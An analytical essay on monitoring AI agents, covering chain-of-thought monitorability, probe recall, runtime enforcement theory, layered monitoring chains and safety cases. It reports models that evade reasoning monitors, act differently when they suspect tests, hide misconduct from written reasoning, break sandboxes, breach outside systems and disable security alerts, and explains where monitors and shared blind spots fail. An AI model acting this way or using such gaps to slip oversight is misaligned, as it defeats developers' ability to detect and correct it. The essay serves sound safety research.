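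By September, that no longer held for OpenAI's newest model. In the company's own tests, on reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled its text in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitors of written reasoning in some tests, but that monitors that also see its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

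Some of this decline seems to come with ordinary progress. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how well models can control their reasoning text and how well they can solve problems without writing any. Models that predict text better after pretraining can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase control. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the results suggest that it will keep falling as models become more capable.

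A finding about which signals help a monitor can reverse when the model changes. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that access to the reasoning improved a weak monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports the opposite in a newer simulation by AISI, where GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AISI points to the risk that models from one family share blind spots. AISI couldn't compare these results with a monitor from another family because OpenAI had asked it to temporarily use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning.

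The reported problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is more that it suspects it is being tested than that its reasoning is hard to read. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's interpretability tools linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

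Knowing that the model recognised a test doesn't show which way its behaviour changed, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement if Mythos 5.2 behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, but otherwise part of the improvement may exist only in tests.

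The same doubt applies to a monitor's recall. If models treat test cases as tests, an auditor has measured recall on a model in an unusual state. Exame cites an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. The test and the sessions no doubt differed in other ways, but the gap is wide enough that an auditor should check whether recall is the same when models suspect an evaluation and when they don't.

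### When to test again

A probe should be retested after any change to the model's weights, even one unrelated to safety. It should also be retested when the model receives a new kind of input, such as longer prompts, another language or a new tool, and after any training that used the monitor or a closely related signal. A monitor that reads only actions is less sensitive to changes in the weights, but a new model may do its tasks differently. Retesting is also needed if the model starts to recognize tests more often, or if the monitor has a confirmed miss in real use.

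Users can change what they do without the developer noticing, so some checks have to run all the time. The easiest is to watch the alarm rate. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate should raise about 100 alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions, give or take 20 if the sessions are independent. If it raises 200, or 30, something has changed. But this check can barely detect a loss of recall. If one session in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that stopped catching bad sessions would raise only about one fewer alarm over 10,000 sessions.

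To detect a drop in recall, the developer needs a stored set of bad cases to run through each new version of the model. For a probe, this means feeding the old conversations to the new model and recording fresh activations. Out of 59 cases, a monitor with 95% recall should miss about three, and one with 80% recall should miss about twelve. These cases only test whether the monitor still catches the old kinds of trouble, so the developer also has to collect new cases from the new model.

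The results also need a fixed standard. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, thezvi describes how the company presents its safety argument for each model as a list of changes from the last one. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged some supporting claims weaker but the conclusions still sound. thezvi considers this more or less unavoidable with such frequent releases, but fears that each small change will be dismissed in turn. If a developer accepts a loss of two percentage points at every release, a monitor that starts at 95% recall will be at 85% after five releases and will miss three times as many bad cases as it did in the original test. An audit report that sets a minimum recall in advance, and expires if the monitor falls below it, would prevent this.

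## What can be guaranteed without looking inside the system?

A payment gateway can refuse every transfer above £10,000, whether a person, an ordinary program or a language model requests it. Retraining the model or giving it longer prompts doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the gateway checks only the amount. Engineers in computer security and safety have designed many systems that stay within limits even though nobody fully understands the main component. These designs are the best argument that partial knowledge can be enough.

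### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do next or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad event must never happen.

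The proof starts from what the monitor can observe, which is a single run. Whether a run breaks the rule must therefore depend on that run alone. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that later steps might correct. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could never act on it. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

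One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file. Enforcing a daily limit on payments takes a little more memory, because the monitor has to keep a running total. It blocks any payment that would take the total over the limit, so an agent can't get around the rule by splitting a large payment into small ones.

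"The task is eventually done" is not a safety property. However long an agent has been idle, it could still finish the task, so there is no moment at which it has broken the rule. Similarly, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't make the seller provide the service. Adding a deadline turns such a rule into a safety property. A monitor can enforce a deadline counted in program steps, but not one in seconds, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

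A monitor also can't enforce rules that compare runs. A program leaks a secret if its output depends on the secret, but one run that prints "7" doesn't show whether the program would have printed "7" with a different secret. Checking whether a model flatters its users also requires comparing runs. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all messages after the program has read a file, but this also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, a monitor could satisfy any safety property by never letting the program start. Monitors that can insert missing steps, as well as halt a program, can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class.

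Even for a safety property, the monitor must see every relevant step and be able to stop it, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Seeing every step can be difficult. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the rule has to include them all. For example, a payment gateway can't stop a transfer that an agent makes with a login to a different bank.

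### A simple part that limits a complex one

Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't simply halt and need something else to take over. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes his Simplex design, which pairs a complex component that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved that a slow, simple sorting program is correct, but can't do the same for a fast, complex one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly,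 even if a person replaces the fast program.

Few outputs are easy to check. Flight software may be unable to tell whether a steering command is correct, but it may be able to calculate whether the aircraft would stay within the range of states that a simpler backup controller can handle. The Simplex architecture rejects any command that might take the aircraft out of that range and accepts the rest. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex, and its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

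Engineers have to verify that the complex part can't corrupt the simple part or the software that switches between them. They also have to verify that the simple part runs on time and works despite every fault they have considered. The guarantee doesn't cover other faults.

A coding agent could fit this design if all its work were reversible. Suppose it can change files only in a workspace with protected backups. The developer doesn't need to know whether each change is good, because a simple program can restore the earlier version. But restoring a backup can't undo an email the agent has already sent, so emails would need a separate check.

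Checking work can also be simple even when doing it is hard. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, and a mechanical checker verifies the proof before the program runs. A language model could write the program, since the check doesn't depend on the author's honesty.

### Programs that fail together

An engineer without a verified component might instead ask several teams to write the same program and take a majority vote of the programs' outputs. This method, N-version programming, works best if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued against that assumption by citing an experiment that Knight and Leveson had published in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

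Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence system. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

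The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average pair. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures in the whole experiment would have been less than one.

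Knight and Leveson traced some joint failures to similar mistakes. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification.

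Difficult inputs can make two programs fail together even when the programs share no mistake. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall, and both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

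The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines, so the rate of joint failure may differ for other problems or larger programs. Knight and Leveson conclude only that an N-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, not that N-version programming is useless.

### When multiplication is justified

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a case where an engineer can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim plausibly that it has no faults. Its limit was one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions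 when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple channel "possibly perfect". Rather than estimate how often it fails, they estimate the probability that it could ever fail. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it fails on at least one possible demand. The reactor stays unprotected only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, this never happens. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. Then

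P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= p_A × p_B.

The last step replaces P(A fails | B is imperfect) with p_A. This is valid because learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that A will fail on this demand. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The bound requires A's failure on a given demand to be independent of whether B has any fault at all, an assumption that is much easier to defend for two reactor protection systems. It doesn't require A and B to fail independently on the same demands, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

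It holds only for known values of p_A and p_B, however, and in practice assessors have to estimate them. One discovery can change both estimates. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels, which makes the bound approximately

C + p_A × p_B.

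Littlewood and Rushby suggest C = 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value, which raises the total in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would cut the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. They think this may be a reason to doubt claims of extremely high reliability, or that their method may be too crude to assess such claims, since C combines real common faults with doubts about the estimates.

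### How far this transfers to AI

For example, A could be a payment agent and B its gateway. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the gateway has a fault that would let any such payment through. If the agent's attempts don't depend on whether the gateway has a fault, and the two share no other weakness, a forbidden payment leaves the account in at most one task in 100,000.

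An agent might not meet that condition because, unlike a reactor protection system, it could notice a fault in the gateway and act on it. Suppose it attempts forbidden payments in 10% of tasks when the gateway has a fault and never otherwise. With a 1% chance of a fault, it still makes an attempt in one task in 1,000 overall. But every attempt coincides with a fault, so the risk is also one in 1,000, a hundred times the bound. To avoid this error, an auditor can measure the agent's attempt rate with a deliberately faulty gateway and use that rate as p_A.

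Part of the guarantee holds even if the auditor knows nothing about the agent. Even if the agent attempted a forbidden payment in every task, one would get through only if the gateway had a fault, so the probability of a failure would be at most 1%. This limit applies to any new version of the model, as long as all payments still go through the gateway and the agent can't alter it.

Many rules for agents have this form. A monitor can block every command that deletes production data unless a named person has approved it, or prevent connections to any address outside a fixed list. The engineer has to identify every route to the forbidden result, including an approved tool that deletes data as a side effect, but doesn't need to know why the agent might take one.

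"The model does not deceive" cannot be specified exactly in terms of observable events. In an experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models gave the same denial about a hidden goal, but one was lying and the other was telling the truth. Any rule that uses only the visible text must treat the two denials alike, so it either blocks an honest answer or allows a lie.

The same gap remains when a monitor can read activations. In Schneider's theory, a monitor can watch any part of a program's state, so it could guarantee that a model never continues after a deception probe's score rises above a threshold t by halting the model at that point. This guarantee covers only the score, and testing is still needed to find out how well the score tracks deception.

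In May 1997, for example, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft's monitoring system treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked exactly as specified, but the property it checked was a poor indicator of the fault it was meant to detect. They conclude that engineers should assess how reliably a property matches the real event, and never assume the match is perfect.

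Developers can sometimes replace a vague rule with a stricter, exact one. For example, if a coding agent might lie about whether its tests passed, the developer could have the test program write that part of the report and give the agent no way to edit it. The agent could not falsify that entry, though it could still choose weak tests or mislead readers elsewhere. For open-ended conversation, a rule strict enough to exclude all deception would probably exclude most useful answers too.

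### Why a probe is not a simple verified channel

A linear probe is simple, but it can't be verified well enough to serve as channel B. An engineer could prove that the code correctly computes w·h + b and compares the result with a threshold. This proof would cover only the last step of the detection. The activations h come from the whole network, and nobody can state exactly which values of h mean that a model is deceiving someone, so the engineer has no specification to verify the probe against.

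Probes also have known misses. In Littlewood and Rushby's method, a single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and the engineers have to replace the channel. Any probe with a measured recall below 100% is certainly imperfect, so p_B = 1. The bound is then p_A × 1 = p_A, which means the probe doesn't lower it. A test with no misses wouldn't change much, because it can only put an upper bound on the miss rate, not show that the probe never misses.

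The probe and the model also share a mechanism, since the probe depends on activations that the model produces. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar dependence in an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A fault in the fuel computer in charge kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and by the system's criteria they hadn't. Further training of a model can likewise change both its behaviour and the signal that should reveal that behaviour to the probe.

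A probe can still reduce risk, and there is a valid way to calculate by how much. If A is the model and m is the share of its bad actions that the probe misses, then

P(a bad action goes undetected) = p_A × m.

This equation needs no assumption of independence, because m is the miss rate on the bad actions that this model takes. With p_A = 10⁻³ and m = 1%, the result is again 10⁻⁵. But the evidence for m has to come from a test on labelled bad actions, which the auditor would have to repeat whenever the model's weights change, whereas a proof that the gateway blocks large payments would still hold.

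## Does a working monitor make the whole system safe?

A probe could detect 99% of an agent's bad actions and still prevent none of them if nobody acts on its alarms. The product p_A × m is the chance that a bad action goes undetected, but a detected action can do just as much harm if the response comes too late.

Five things have to go right. The monitor must be running on the activity, the probe must raise an alarm, a reviewer must confirm that the alarm is real, someone must respond in time, and the response must prevent the harm. If "stopped" stands for the last two together, then

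P(prevented) = P(covered) × P(alarm | covered) × P(confirmed | alarm) × P(stopped | confirmed).

Suppose a company's monitor covers 95% of attempts at some harm, the probe raises an alarm on 90% of those, the reviewer confirms 80% of the real alarms, and the response stops 90% of the confirmed attempts. The result is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62.

Of 1,000 attempts, the monitor covers 950, the probe flags 855, the reviewer confirms 684 and the response stops about 616. The company could truthfully report that its probe has 90% recall, yet about 384 attempts would succeed.

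A better probe wouldn't help much. Raising its recall from 90% to 99% would raise the share of attempts prevented from 62% to 68%, whereas raising the reviewer's rate from 80% to 95% would raise it to 73%. Four equally reliable steps would each have to work 97.4% of the time to prevent 90% of attempts.

The total also shows how much the monitor adds to a safety claim. Suppose the claim is that a harm occurs in at most one session in a million. Without a monitor, the claim holds only if the agent attempts the harm at most once per million sessions. With a chain that prevents 62% of attempts, the limit rises to about 2.6 attempts per million sessions.

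Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the multiplication doesn't assume that the links fail independently. But the company has to measure each rate on the cases that reach that link. A reviewer who confirms 80% of real alarms in a test where half the alarms are real may confirm a smaller share when only one in 100 is real.

### Filters and backups

Reviewers mainly serve to remove false alarms. In the earlier example, with 100 bad sessions in a million, a monitor raised 10,094 alarms, of which 95 were real. A reviewer that confirms 80% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones would pass on 76 real alarms and about 500 false ones, raising precision from 0.94% to 13%. A second reviewer with the same rates and independent errors would leave 61 real alarms and 25 false ones. Most of the remaining alarms would be real, but the system would catch 61 of the 100 bad sessions instead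 of 95.

These reviewers are filters, since every one of them has to pass a case on before anyone responds. A backup checks everything, including what the first monitor missed, and an alarm from either is enough. If four layers each miss 10% of bad cases independently, together they would miss 34% as filters but only one in 10,000 as backups. A company that advertises four layers of monitoring could mean either arrangement.

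Shared blind spots are most damaging to backups. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of bad cases and a second misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 2%. Now suppose 5% of bad cases are of a kind that neither can detect, and that their misses on the rest are independent. The first then misses 5.3% of the rest and the second 15.8%, so the share that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158 ≈ 5.8%.

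That rate is almost three times the product of the two monitors' miss rates, and adding a third monitor with the same blind spot could not bring it below 5%.

When filters run in sequence, a shared blind spot does less damage, because the reviewer can't lose a case that the probe has already missed. If the probe and the reviewer tend to catch the same cases, the reviewer will confirm more than its usual share of what the probe flags. This overlap becomes a problem when the company uses the reviewer to find out what the probe missed.

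Layers that read the same chain of thought can share blind spots, because a model that reveals less in it weakens them all. *astra is hard to monitor* reproduces OpenAI's warning that, if future models lose monitorability as GPT-6 Astra did, the company would soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including activations. Using related models can also create shared blind spots, as AISI warned, and monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

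### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it responds when probes flag a problem. In July 2026, agents in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring that the company announced in August. Probes checked every token that a model generated and passed possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. The responsible teams were then expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company estimated that the system added 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

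On 29 October, OpenAI described an expanded version with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The early layers take little compute, and the later ones examine fewer cases in more depth.

| Layer | Who or what checks | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations |
| 1 | A language model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigative agent | The agent's wider history, with the option of running code in isolation |
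| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript compared with network logs, other system records and past incidents |

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many possible risks as they can, even if that causes some false alarms. This is sensible for a first filter because later layers can remove false alarms but can't recover a case that never reaches them. The company also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag because, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

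Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to layer 1: reinforcement learning of frontier models, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which could mean that they flag nearly everything in such traffic, and so save no compute there, or that they aren't sensitive enough. In either case, layer 1 still monitors the traffic. Skipping the probes removes the risk that they filter out a bad case, but it requires more reviews. It also means that the probes' recall has no bearing on safety in some of OpenAI's most sensitive work.

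The layers are mostly filters, so a case normally has to pass through layers 0, 1 and 2, and sometimes 3, before a person hears of it. The random sample is a small backup that sends the reviewer one in 20 of the bad cases the probes miss. If the probes catch 90% of bad cases, 90.5% reach the reviewer.

OpenAI's monitoring coverage depends on the model. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic and, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, every training run, evaluation and environment with tools. For the other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI reportedly monitors most workloads.

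The weakest link that OpenAI acknowledges is the human response. High-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts can pause the work automatically. But false alarms make it impractical to page people around the clock for every alert, so only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic reach people during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. In terms of the worked example, false alarms at the second link lower the probability at the fourth, because they affect when people are willing to be on call.

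An agent can also accidentally stop a monitor's alerts from reaching the people who should respond. In December, OpenAI described an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications too. With those alerts disabled, even a detector with perfect recall would not have notified anyone.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks in July and August. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that reviews could come late in long runs. The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could withhold confidential information from the summary, and the testers didn't assess the later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the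 weaknesses and is still working on one. A monitor can miss some of the traffic it is meant to cover even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

A version for customers handles flagged cases differently from the internal system. It monitors tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it can pause a conversation and notify the user or the customer's own security team, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It covers one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but not another, and commitments not to retain some customers' data can limit the context available to it. Evidence about the internal system therefore can't support claims about external use without further tests.

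### A replay and a live alarm

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new monitors. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before Hugging Face's systems were breached in the real incident. This is good evidence that the new monitors recognise this activity, and that the alert came early enough for a prompt response to prevent the breach.

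The replay is much weaker evidence about the other links. It assumes coverage of 100%, but the misalignment monitors weren't running on the July evaluation at all. It also can't show whether anyone would have acted on an alert. According to Diario TI, alerts from evaluations reach people only in working hours, so an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is about twice the margin in the replay. An automatic pause would avoid this delay, but it's unclear from the reports whether one would have applied here.

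One incident is also a very small test. By the formula for a clean test, a monitor that catches its only case could still miss up to 95% of cases. OpenAI also expanded the system in response to this incident and could study the records while doing so, so the case wasn't a fresh one. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result.

OpenAI does test its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, though the company acknowledges that it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's October post doesn't give the detection rates. An outsider therefore can't put numbers into the chain for OpenAI as we did for the imaginary company.

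In a second incident, in September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened containment. In some ways this is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors raised a real alarm during the run and the person who responded didn't know in advance that there was something to find.

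But the model had already had access to the internet when the alarm came. The monitor detected the failure of the sandbox and didn't prevent it. Whether a response within 18 minutes is fast enough depends on the harm in question. For a response to work,

time to alarm + time to review + time to pause < time until the harm is done.

The July breach left more than 30 hours for detection and response. But an agent may need only a few seconds to send a confidential file to an outside address, and an alarm afterwards can't help. To prevent that kind of harm, the company has to block the action before it happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly places monitoring alongside model alignment, sandboxing and blocking safeguards.

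OpenAI lets its monitors check activity after it happens, partly to avoid training models against them, because it has seen models respond to such training by leaving misconduct out of their written reasoning. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample, leaves the reward unchanged and investigates separately, so training doesn't wait for the result.

The September case is also limited as evidence because we know about it through the monitor that caught it. If the monitor had missed a similar event that month, the company might have had nothing to report. A list of successful detections therefore can't show what share of incidents a monitor detects.

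### Estimating the misses from a random sample

OpenAI's 5% sample could provide that missing share, for the traffic that goes through the probes. Suppose the probes leave a large amount of traffic unflagged, the reviewer checks a random 5% of it, and investigators confirm two bad cases. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own. Each missed case had a one in 20 chance of landing in the sample, so the best estimate of the total is

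2 / 0.05 = 40,

including the two already found.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases. If the true number of missed cases were N, the sample would contain 0.05N on average, and the actual count would approximately follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of finding two or more cases would be 2.5% if the average were 0.24, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be 2.5% if the average were 7.2. Dividing these two averages by 0.05 gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 144 missed cases.

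Even a sample with no bad cases would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 60 misses in the full traffic. A larger sample narrows the range. If the company reviewed 20% of the unflagged traffic and confirmed eight cases, the estimate would again be 40, but with an interval of about 17 to 79.

To estimate recall, the company also needs the number of bad cases that the probes flagged. If investigators confirmed 160 of those in the same period, the probes' recall would be 160 / (160 + 40) = 80%. Given the interval for the misses, recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%.

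All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad case it sees. If it recognises only 80%, two confirmed cases imply 50 misses, with an interval of about 6 to 181. The estimate of the probes' recall would stay at 80% if the reviewer had the same recognition rate on flagged and unflagged traffic, because the correction would increase the counts of caught and missed cases by the same factor. More likely, the reviewer does worse on the cases the probes missed, since some cases are hard for both. Suppose it recognises 80% of the bad cases that the probes flag and 40% of those they don't. Then the probes caught 200 bad cases and missed 100, so their recall is 67%.

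In the worst case, both the probes and the reviewer miss some kind of misbehaviour. A larger random sample won't help, because the reviewer will miss any examples it contains. The company can reduce this risk by having people, or a model from another developer, review part of the sample, and by comparing the sample with network logs and other records that don't depend on the agent's account of its work.

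As in a clean test, the cases counted have to be independent. We can't use the sample to draw conclusions about traffic that skips the probes or agents that run outside the monitoring system.

### A shorter chain for misuse

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to deal with misuse, in which a person asks a model for help with something harmful, in this case chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's internal monitors mainly look for a different problem, an agent that goes beyond its instructions on its own.

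Anthropic's probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and smooths its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd token can't raise an alarm. It screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model trained as a classifier. Attacks were less successful against the combined score than against either score alone. The probe and the classifier make somewhat different errors, so combining them helps more than combining two copies of the same probe would.

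In live traffic, the system refused 0.05% of requests, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would be refused, compared with 3,800 refused by the earlier version. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run Anthropic's newer classifier on every exchange. At Google, Kramár and colleagues also got fewer errors when their probe sent only 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash than when Flash judged everything.

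Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. They found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier version and 0.009 for the newer classifier alone. In over 1,700 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

These figures are impressive, but five vulnerabilities in a million attempts doesn't mean the system misses only five in a million harmful requests. One vulnerability could let through many requests, and an attempt may contain nothing harmful. The comparison between versions is more informative than the absolute number, if the attackers were equally skilled and worked under similar conditions.

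Alarms about misuse are easier to act on than alarms about misalignment. The harm is a dangerous answer, which the system can withhold automatically, without waiting for a person. Each false alarm therefore affects a user directly, so the refusal rate has to be very low. The harmful content also appears in the conversation, so people can usually agree on the label. When an agent misleads its developer, the text may not show whether anything is wrong, and withholding a message won't undo an action the agent has already taken. Good results against misuse therefore show that probes that need little compute can work in a live product, but they don't show how well the same design would catch misalignment.

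### How a safety case joins the links

To make a claim about the whole system, a developer needs an argument that connects these separate results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

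*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the idea for AI, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would prevent one, that the system can be trusted even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Clymer and colleagues also propose that developers assess the parts of a system separately and then consider how they could fail in combination. A probe mostly supports the argument about outside measures, as one part among several. It could contribute to an argument about trust only if the probe not flagging anything were good evidence that the system had no fault of any form.

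A safety case starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. A defeater is a specific reason one of these steps might be wrong. It can cast doubt on the evidence ("some of the test labels are wrong"), on the inference from it ("the model has changed since the test") or on the claim itself ("the agent deleted a database yesterday"). The developer answers the defeater with more evidence, weakens the claim, or leaves the defeater unresolved but visible to readers.

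Current practice is some way from this. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning that rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover training but not deployment. Some of them would produce evidence that a safety case needs. For example, storing an agent's transcripts so that they can't be altered makes a later investigation more trustworthy. In December, OpenAI said it also plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, and the company can then test whether its safeguards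 would still detect and contain the misbehavior.

A short example shows where a probe fits in a safety argument. The top claim is that a coding agent deletes production data without permission in at most one session in a million. Suppose the company delays every deletion by an hour so that there is time to cancel it, and uses a probe to look for destructive actions.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | A possible defeater |
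|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts such a deletion in at most 5 sessions in a million | Command logs from about 600,000 independent sessions without an attempt | The agent may get kinds of work that the logs don't include |
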